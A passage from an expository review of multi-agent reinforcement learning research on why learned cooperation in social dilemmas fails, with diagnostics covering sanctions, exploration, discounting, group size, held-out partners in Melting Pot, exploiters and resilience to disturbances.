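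A similar problem arises when several acts happen at once, because the return mixes their consequences. Suppose a sanction of 2 with $q=0.8$ makes cooperating better by 0.6 per episode, while everything else in the game makes returns vary with a standard deviation of 6. The agent would need about 800 episodes with cooperation and 800 without before the difference in average return was twice its standard error. A sanction of 5 makes cooperating better by 3, so about 32 episodes of each kind would be enough. A sanction just above the deterrence threshold may therefore work in theory but fail in a run of ordinary length. This could partly explain why Tang and colleagues, who calculated a threshold of 0.1 in their public goods game, saw full cooperation at every punishment cost only with sanctions of 0.3 or more.

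Partial observation slows learning further. Du and colleagues note that agents with a partial view need more experience to encounter the full variety of situations, and that noisy observations make learning less stable. An agent hit from outside its view may be unable to tell whether it was punished for greed or hit at random. To test for this, the experimenter can mark the punished act in the agent's observation. If cooperation then appears, the agent lacked information, and a wider view or a longer memory may help.

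Tang and colleagues conclude that the standard learners that kept taking the other agent's coins in Coin never learned that this would lead to punishment. But these agents also failed to learn to punish effectively, so taking coins may not have reliably led to punishment. The run with scripted peers would distinguish the two explanations.

Changing how the algorithm assigns credit can directly help agents learn to cooperate, and may have done so for Smit and Santos's agents. But the designer has to know beforehand which act earned the reward.

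### Exploration, learning rate and chance

Learners may fail to reach cooperation even where it is stable. Q-learning agents usually explore by choosing a random action with a small probability, called the exploration rate. Their learning rate sets how far each new result moves an estimate. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied how these settings affect two agents that play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember only the previous round. Three strategies can be stable when both agents use them:

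- always defect
- grim trigger, which cooperates only after a round in which both agents cooperated
- win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after any round in which both agents made the same move

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from an accidental defection, but grim trigger rarely recovers. Suppose each agent explores 1 per cent of the time and so makes an unintended move in 0.5 per cent of rounds. After an accidental defection, two agents using win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round and then resume cooperating. Two grim-trigger agents keep defecting until both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds. Since accidents end their cooperation about once in 100 rounds, they both cooperate in only about 0.25 per cent of rounds.

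Barfuss and Meylahn therefore measured how often agents learned win-stay, lose-shift from random starting estimates.

| How the agents learned | Share that reached win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Perfect information, each update replaces the old estimate | At most 1.6% |
| Perfect information, learning and exploration rates below 0.1 | At most 40–50% |
| Limited samples, with chance fluctuations | Over 80% |

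Chance fluctuations can shift agents' estimates enough for the agents to move away from defection. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift then lasts because noise dislodges it less easily than the other two strategies. Exploration also had to be moderate, since a rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation and very low rates slowed learning.

Stopping a run too early can also make slow learning look like failure. Barfuss and Meylahn, whose evidence comes only from the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, found that agents took about a million steps to reach high cooperation when they updated after every step, and about 100,000 when they updated from batches of experience. They think an early experiment by Sandholm and Crites was stopped too soon.

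Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, calculate that noise shrinks with the square root of batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. In a Stag Hunt where agents began by defecting, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner. Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent effect of batch size in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it makes sense to try several sizes instead of always choosing a small one.

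If runs with identical settings end in opposite outcomes, chance probably decides which stable state the agents reach. Zhao and colleagues saw this on their grid with a fine of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.525. Small clusters of cooperators grew to fill the grid in one run and died out in another. At a punishment cost of 0.5, a compact patch of cooperators placed on the grid at the start expanded steadily.

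Adding agents that already cooperate may therefore help. In their reputation experiments, Anastassacos and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the population with agents whose behaviour was fixed, and rewarded the learners for how well they would do against a copy of themselves. Together, these changes produced at least 90 per cent cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was five times its cost.

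Another remedy is to vary exploration between agents. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, gave 40,000 Q-learning agents on a grid reputations from 0 to 100. An agent's exploration rate depended on the difference between its own reputation, $\rho_i$, and its neighbours' average, $\bar\rho$:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon_0^{\,1+\tanh[\eta(\rho_i-\bar\rho)/100]}.$$

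With a baseline rate $\varepsilon_0$ of 0.02 and $\eta=1$, an agent whose reputation is 50 points below its neighbours' explores about 12 per cent of the time, and one 50 points above about 0.3 per cent. Agents with low reputations therefore try cooperating more often, while those with high reputations rarely defect by accident. Cooperation rose under this rule and fell when Li and colleagues reversed it. The effect remained when reputation contributed nothing to reward.

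Cooperation also dropped at intermediate baseline exploration rates, and approached 50 per cent when actions were almost entirely random. A cooperation rate near 50 per cent may therefore mean only that agents are exploring too much. Li and colleagues tested their rule only in a Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid.

Too little exploration can make agents appear to have learned to cooperate when they have not. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, Geng and colleagues found that agents with optimistic starting estimates can keep cooperating even though defection earns a higher reward. They rarely try defecting, so they are slow to correct their estimate of its value. In a game with the standard incentives, this can happen only when the exploration rate is below about 29 per cent. Raising exploration for a while is a simple check, since this kind of cooperation disappears once agents explore enough.

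### Looking far enough ahead

Retaliation can sustain cooperation only if agents give enough weight to later rewards. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, then defects forever. As with tit-for-tat, A can get 2 in every round by cooperating, or 3 once and 1 from then on by defecting, so cooperating is better when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is $(T-R)/(T-P)$.

The discount factor here applies to each round, but in a grid game it usually applies to each step. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per step and B can retaliate only after 100 steps, the discount factor for one encounter is about 0.37, which is too low for the threat to work. The threat works only if B can retaliate within about 69 steps. A discount factor that looks high can therefore be too low on a large map where agents seldom meet.

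Learners can also fail when $\gamma$ is well above 0.5. Always defecting is stable at every discount factor, so agents that start there may never find out what mutual cooperation is worth. Exploration weakens the threat as well, because some defections will happen whatever A does. With the standard payoffs, the formula that Geng and colleagues derive for grim trigger becomes

$$\gamma>\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)(2-\varepsilon)},$$

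where $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate.

| Exploration rate | 1% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor must exceed | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.84 | No value is enough |

The standard payoffs also rule out win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that recovers from accidents. An agent that defects against it gets 3 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, while one that keeps cooperating gets 2 twice. Cooperating would be better only if $2+2\gamma>3+\gamma$, which requires $\gamma$ above 1. Two such learners cannot settle on tit-for-tat either, because once A is patient enough to cooperate with it, A does equally well by always cooperating and has no incentive to keep its own threat to retaliate. Grim trigger is then the only cooperative strategy they can settle on, and a single accident ends its cooperation.

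Agents are more likely to learn to cooperate in a milder dilemma. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 5, win-stay, lose-shift is stable for any discount factor above 0.25. Geng and colleagues used those payoffs with a discount factor of 0.999 and found, in results averaged over 100 runs, that agents starting from defection learned the strategy. The agents' actions were completely random at first, and exploration was then reduced to 1 per cent. A comparison group with memory could therefore learn to cooperate in the milder game without any added feedback.

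The same reasoning applies to reputation, but partners also have to see it. Geng and colleagues show that helping only agents with a good reputation is stable under image scoring if

$$\gamma q>\frac{c}{b},$$

where $c$ is the cost of helping, $b$ the benefit and $q$ now the chance that a partner sees the reputation. With $c/b=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, the discount factor must be above 0.625. At $q=0.2$, no discount factor is high enough. In a simulation with $q=0.9$, $b=5$ and $c=1$, agents moved from constant defection to this strategy, but the designer had already fixed one part of it by making them always defect against partners with a bad reputation.

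### Group size and uncertain payoffs

In a larger group, each agent's behaviour has less effect on what happens next. Geng and colleagues studied a public goods game in which the pool multiplies contributions by $r_A$ in a good state and $r_B$ in a degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the share of defectors, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Agents can see the current state. If $\gamma(r_A-r_B)$ is at least 1, cooperating in both states is stable when the group size $n$ satisfies

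$$n<r_A+\gamma(r_A-r_B).$$

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2, the limit is about 4.4 at $\gamma=0.999$ and 3.9 at $\gamma=0.7$, so the largest groups that can sustain cooperation have four and three members respectively. In simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. The formula is specific to this game, but larger groups also failed more often in the Commons Harvest experiments that Willis and colleagues ran.

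To check for this cause, the experimenter can train smaller groups while keeping each agent's return on its own contribution fixed. Otherwise, a smaller group may cooperate simply because each member loses less by contributing.

More peers can make sanctions stronger if the sanctions add up. For example, four peers that each punish with a probability of 0.2 impose 0.8 sanctions on average. But more peers can also make more mistakes. *Test-then-Punish* (2026), a theoretical study of players who punish after a statistical test detects a deviation, points out that larger groups need stricter tests because each extra player adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly accuses a cooperator 1 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 5 per cent in a group of five and about 39 per cent in a group of 50. Keeping the larger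 group's risk near 5 per cent requires an error rate of about 0.1 per cent per test. Stricter tests take longer to detect real defectors, which brings back the problem of delay.

Uncertainty about payoffs can change both how large a sanction must be and whether cooperation is desirable. Suppose five agents can each contribute 1 point, and the pool multiplies contributions by 3 in half the episodes and by 0.5 in the rest. A contributor loses 0.4 when the multiplier is 3 and 0.9 when it is 0.5. An expected fine of 0.5 is enough if agents know that the multiplier is 3. If they cannot tell which multiplier applies, their average loss from contributing is 0.65, so the same fine fails. An expected fine of 0.7 would make them contribute in both kinds of episode, although each contribution at the lower multiplier reduces the group's total by 0.5.

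*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) shows the same tension. Intrinsic rewards, which come from inside the agent instead of the game, increased cooperation under uncertainty in every environment. When the experimenters also added reputation and "steering agents" that bias a population towards cooperation, the effect of intrinsic rewards depended on the game. They increased cooperation in the mixed-motive environment when 30 per cent of the population were steering agents. In the competitive environment, they reduced cooperation when at least half the population were steering agents, which partly corrected excessive optimism. A rise in cooperation is therefore a poor test of a remedy unless the experimenter also knows when cooperating helps the group.

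Altmann and colleagues' 2026 experiments with changing rewards address a related problem, but the payoffs there changed in size and kept the same order. The most direct check is to reveal the true payoffs to the agents. If the agents then cooperate only where doing so raises the total payoff, uncertainty about the payoffs was the cause.

### Causes, signs and remedies

A run can have several of these problems at once, so the experimenter should change one thing at a time. The last column lists the main settings behind each diagnosis.

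| Cause | Sign | Check | Remedy | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback is too weak | Cooperation is no higher than without feedback, or lower | Force a defection and compare the gain with the later loss | Increase the sanction, or aim it better | Public goods, a grid Prisoner's Dilemma and a trading game; the abrupt threshold only on the grid |
| Recipient cannot connect feedback with the act | Sanctions follow defection reliably, but behaviour doesn't change | Sanction immediately, or mark the act in the observation | Shorten the delay, widen the view or enlarge the sanction | Indirect evidence from a berry game and Coin |
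| Learning never reaches cooperation | Identical runs end differently | Start from cooperation, and train for longer | Adjust exploration and learning rates, or add cooperators | Learning rate: iterated Prisoner's Dilemma only. Reputation-based exploration: a grid Prisoner's Dilemma only |
| Agents discount the future too heavily | Cooperation breaks down even when agents start with it | Raise the discount factor, and count the steps before retaliation | Make retaliation quicker, or reduce exploration | Proofs for repeated two-player games, with simulations of the same games |
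| Group is too large | Smaller groups cooperate | Change the group size but keep the return on a contribution fixed | Use smaller groups and stricter tests before punishing | The size formula: one public goods game only |
| Payoffs are uncertain | Agents make the same choice whether or not it helps the group | Reveal the payoffs | Give agents better information before adding rewards | One set of experiments with several payoff settings |

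## Testing whether cooperation lasts

Cooperation in a trained group may depend on continuing feedback, familiar partners or a stable environment. To test this, the experimenter saves the group and changes one of these conditions at a time in two copies. One copy has frozen policies, which show what the agents learned, and the other keeps learning, which shows whether cooperation is stable. A third copy should keep training with nothing changed, because cooperation can decline even then, as it did when Vinitsky and colleagues kept training their classifiers.

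### Switching the feedback off

The most direct test is to stop all gifts, penalties and reputation rewards. What the result means depends on whether the agents are still learning.

| After feedback stops | Frozen policies | Policies that keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate collapse | The agents were reacting to feedback they could see, such as a partner's reputation | The same, because learning is usually too slow to explain it |
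| Slow decay | Something in the environment is running down, such as the apple supply | Selfish incentives are probably undoing cooperation |
| Persistence | The agents do not need to see feedback to cooperate | Cooperation has become each agent's best choice, or unlearning is slow |

Cooperation can persist in the frozen copy for a trivial reason. If gifts enter an agent's reward but not its observations, a frozen policy cannot react when they stop, so its behaviour stays the same.

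Persistence in the learning copy can mislead too, because agents that rarely defect are slow to unlearn cooperation. Suppose a policy-gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability $p$, which it computes from a score with the logistic function. Without feedback, cooperating costs it 1 point whatever its partner does, so each update lowers the score by $\beta p(1-p)$ on average, where $\beta$ is the learning rate. The number of updates before $p$ falls to one half is then roughly

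$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{1}{1-p}-\frac{1}{p}+2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

| Cooperation rate when feedback stops | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates until it reaches 50%, with $\beta=0.01$ | 1,300 | 10,800 | 101,000 |

After 5,000 updates, the first agent would mostly defect and the second would still cooperate about 98 per cent of the time, although both have the same incentive to defect. The experimenter can shorten the wait by moderately raising exploration in the learning copy.

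Two experiments come close to this test. Lupu and Precup tested saved Harvest agents with both beams disabled, but those from late in training had already stopped giving. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that shared some of their rewards, and they still cooperated when tested without sharing. However, the designer imposed the sharing, not peers. Both experiments tested fixed policies, so neither shows whether selfish learning would later undo the cooperation.

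### Bringing in unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can come to rely on one another's habits, such as which of them cleans the river. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, checks for this by pairing trained agents with partners they did not train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the tests with 21 environments and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded them to more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios.

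A researcher first trains a population in one of the environments, by any method, and then fixes its policies. In each scenario, agents from this population fill some of the places and held-out agents fill the rest. The designers trained the held-out agents to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning the river only when others clean. The score is the average return of the researcher's agents, which are called residents if they outnumber the held-out agents and visitors if they are outnumbered.

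The 2021 version also has scenarios in which every player is a copy of the same agent. These reveal which agents do well only because other agents do a different job. In a chemistry game, for example, one algorithm's agents scored well in training and with unfamiliar agents but poorly with copies of themselves.

In both versions, "prosocial" agents, which learned from the group's average reward, scored lower overall than selfish ones. In the 2021 Stag Hunt, two of the three prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored much closer to random with new partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

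The Stag Hunt failure may depend on the training set-up. When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with revised algorithms, prosocial agents did best in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Harvest. No agents learned to cooperate in Coin. Their scores there looked high because the scale ran from the worst agent to the best, and random agents did very badly.

These results show that a high return in training is poor evidence of how agents will treat strangers or be treated by them. But the agents got their prosocial reward from the designer, so we cannot tell from this work how well cooperation learned from peer feedback would transfer.

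The score also excludes the held-out partners' returns. In the 2021 scenarios with visitors, these partners generally earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. An agent could therefore lower its score by being a better partner. To measure prosocial behaviour as an increase in the group's total return, the experimenter has to add both populations' returns.

### What the contest rewarded

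*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest held in 2023. In the final evaluation, 23 teams were tested on 51 unseen scenarios in four environments. Eight teams beat the best earlier algorithm. However, the winning entry consisted of hand-written rules, and many high-scoring entries left the held-out agents with poor returns.

The winning team's agents cooperated partly by recognising one another. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, in a territory game they began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour that did not perform it as an outsider. In Cleanup they lined up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the river became cleaners. Trivedi and colleagues also describe a video in which two submitted agents eliminated the only outsider and then shared the territory. The contest's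 main score rewarded this kind of cooperation within a group at an outsider's expense.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest using labels for what each scenario demanded, such as reciprocity or following a convention. They estimated how likely each entry was to meet each of seven demands, and how well it did when a demand was absent. The top entries outperformed the others mainly where the demands were absent, while some lower-scoring entries were better than them at reciprocity and following conventions.

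Part of this pattern follows from their model, which multiplies seven factors, one for each demand. When a demand is absent, its factor is the entry's baseline rate. For a scenario with none of the demands, the predicted score is therefore the baseline rate to the seventh power, which is 0.48 for a rate of 0.90 and 0.70 for a rate of 0.95. Since most demands appeared in only a few scenarios, an entry with a high average score almost had to have a high baseline. The finding that some low scorers reciprocated better is more informative, although Tešić and colleagues caution that estimates for rare demands are imprecise.

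Researchers still test agents with held-out partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a mining game in which iron gives one agent 1 point, while gold gives two agents 8 points each if both mine it within three steps. The agents train on a small map and then meet cooperators, defectors and a mixture of the two on a larger one. Changing both the map and the partners makes the test harder, but a failure could then come from either change.

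### When a defector joins the group

An exploiter is a partner that takes advantage of cooperation, and adding one to a group tests whether the group can defend itself. Suppose one defector joins five cooperators, and each agent plays every other once per round, with the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The defector earns 3 from every pairing. Each cooperator earns 2 from each of the four other cooperators and 0 from the defector, an average of 8/5 = 1.6 per pairing.

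| Average payoff per pairing | Newcomer | Each of the original five |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Newcomer defects, and the five cooperate with everyone | 3 | 1.6 |
| Newcomer defects, and the five defect only against it | 1 | 1.8 |
| Newcomer defects, and the five defect against everyone | 1 | 1 |

If the other five stop cooperating with the newcomer, it goes from scoring 1.4 more than they do to scoring 0.8 less. Defecting then earns the newcomer 1 point less per pairing than cooperating would. If the five cooperate unconditionally, they lose 0.4 per pairing compared with a group that has no defector, and the newcomer has no reason to change. If they defect against everyone, they deter the newcomer equally well but lose all the benefit of cooperating with one another.

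The group also has to respond quickly. If the five take a fraction $f$ of the rounds to identify the newcomer as a defector, the newcomer averages $1+2f$ and each of the five averages $1.8-0.2f$. The newcomer earns less than it would have by cooperating if $f$ is below one half, but more than the others if $f$ is above about 0.36. At $f=0.4$, for example, it averages 1.8 and the others average 1.72. Between these two thresholds, a newcomer that learns from its own return should learn to cooperate, whereas agents that copy whoever is most successful would copy the defector.

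This defence requires agents to treat partners differently, which the fishing group with one antisocial language model had no way to do.

The contest's test partners for the Prisoner's Dilemma are a useful starting set, including unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and agents that cooperate until someone has defected against them once, twice or three times, and then always defect. Testing with the unconditional cooperators matters as much as testing with the defectors, because it can reveal an agent that defects against both, and so is not reciprocating, or one that exploits cooperators by defecting only against them.

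A harder test is to freeze the trained group and train a new selfish agent inside it. Melting Pot already trains exploiters this way against its held-out partners, to estimate the highest possible score. If the newcomer learns to cooperate, the group's response is enough to deter defection, at least for the strategies the newcomer has tried. If it learns to defect and earns more than 2 per pairing, the group is exploitable.

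### Learning to reciprocate from uncertain relationships

Agents that meet only cooperators in training don't learn how to respond to a defector. Baker varies the partners by randomizing how much weight agents give to one another's rewards. At the start of each episode, the algorithm divides the agents into groups, which may contain a single agent. Each agent then learns from a weighted average of its own reward and those of its group. The agents see noisy versions of the weights, and each agent has its own level of noise, so an agent that can't be sure how much a partner values its reward has to judge by the partner's behaviour.

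These rules produce varied partners. With two agents, half of all episodes involve no sharing. In the other half, an agent's weight on its partner is above one third in three cases out of four. An agent with a weight that high does better by cooperating even in a single round, both with the standard payoffs and with Baker's (4, 2, 0 and −2). An agent therefore has a partner with such a weight in about three episodes out of eight, and a more selfish partner in the rest.

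Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, without reward sharing or noise, over ten independent runs. Agents trained selfishly always defected. Those trained with uncertain relationships learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defected more against a scripted defector than against a scripted cooperator. Uncertainty was important for this, since reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and knew it.

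Some agents also learned to judge strangers by reputation. In groups of three, one agent watched the other two play before meeting a scripted partner for the first time. It defected much more often if it had seen that partner defect. Agents were worse at telling a proven cooperator from a defector over a longer history, but did better when they had also trained against earlier versions of one another.

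In a survival game with enough food for two of the three agents, the same training reduced deaths and raised average reward, so the agents were more prosocial as measured by total reward. But in some settings one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had formed a coalition and mostly kept it away from the food. As in the contest, researchers testing cooperation need to record who is left out.

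Baker's results suggest a way to prepare agents for exploiters before adding peer feedback. In the survival game, however, coalitions were still imperfect after 1,000 training iterations, which took about 3.8 million episodes.

### Disturbing the environment

Cooperation may also fail when the environment changes, even if the partners stay the same. For example, Altmann and colleagues study changing reward scales, and Phan and colleagues study lost messages. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) is a newer project on how agents adapt socially in sequential dilemmas whose environments keep changing.

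*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to maintain its collective performance under disturbance through coordinated behaviour. It measures this by comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one, both while performance is falling and while it recovers. The comparison covers each agent's consumption, the apples remaining, inequality, and how long agents wait between apples.

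They then combine the results with a harmonic mean, which gives low values more influence, so a group can't make up for starving one agent by preserving plenty of apples. If three measures score 1 and the fourth scores 0.25, the harmonic mean is about 0.57, while the ordinary average is about 0.81.

Because the comparison is relative, a group that eats little to begin with can look resilient. Suppose cooperators eat 100 apples undisturbed and 70 after a disturbance, while defectors eat 20 and 18. The defectors retain 90 per cent of their consumption and the cooperators only 70 per cent, but the cooperators still eat almost four times as much. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had a similar problem when some of their agents achieved high resilience by hardly eating, so they also considered total reward when choosing a method.

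Their chosen method does not use peer feedback. It ranks 500 recordings of random play by resilience and learns a reward function that favours the better ones. Both agents then learn from this shared reward plus a reward for their own apples. The test took place in a small version of Harvest with two agents and one tree, and introduced three disturbances over 5,000 steps:

- the removal of apples at step 1,250
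- slower regrowth from step 2,500
- random movement by one agent from step 3,750 to step 3,900

Agents with the combined reward ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of 500 episodes, far less often than any comparison group. They also ate more apples in total and made the supply last longer. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of agents rewarded only for their own apples, but not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX, a method for coordinating a team.

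A larger test used four agents, three trees and one removal of apples, over 50 episodes.

| | Combined reward | Own apples only |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Apples eaten | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Steps before the episode ended, out of 2,000 | 1,923 | 1,450 |
| Episodes in which agents ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The difference in resilience was again not statistically significant, although the combined reward led to significantly longer episodes and higher total rewards. The clearest benefit in both tests was that agents exhausted the apples less often, which is a simpler result than the resilience score is meant to capture. The comparisons are also between episodes rather than training runs.

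Researchers could learn more from the same disturbances by applying them to two copies of a group trained with peer feedback, one with the feedback left on and one with it switched off. If only the copy with feedback recovers, the agents need their peers' reactions to adapt. If both recover equally well, what the agents learned before the disturbance was enough for them to recover.
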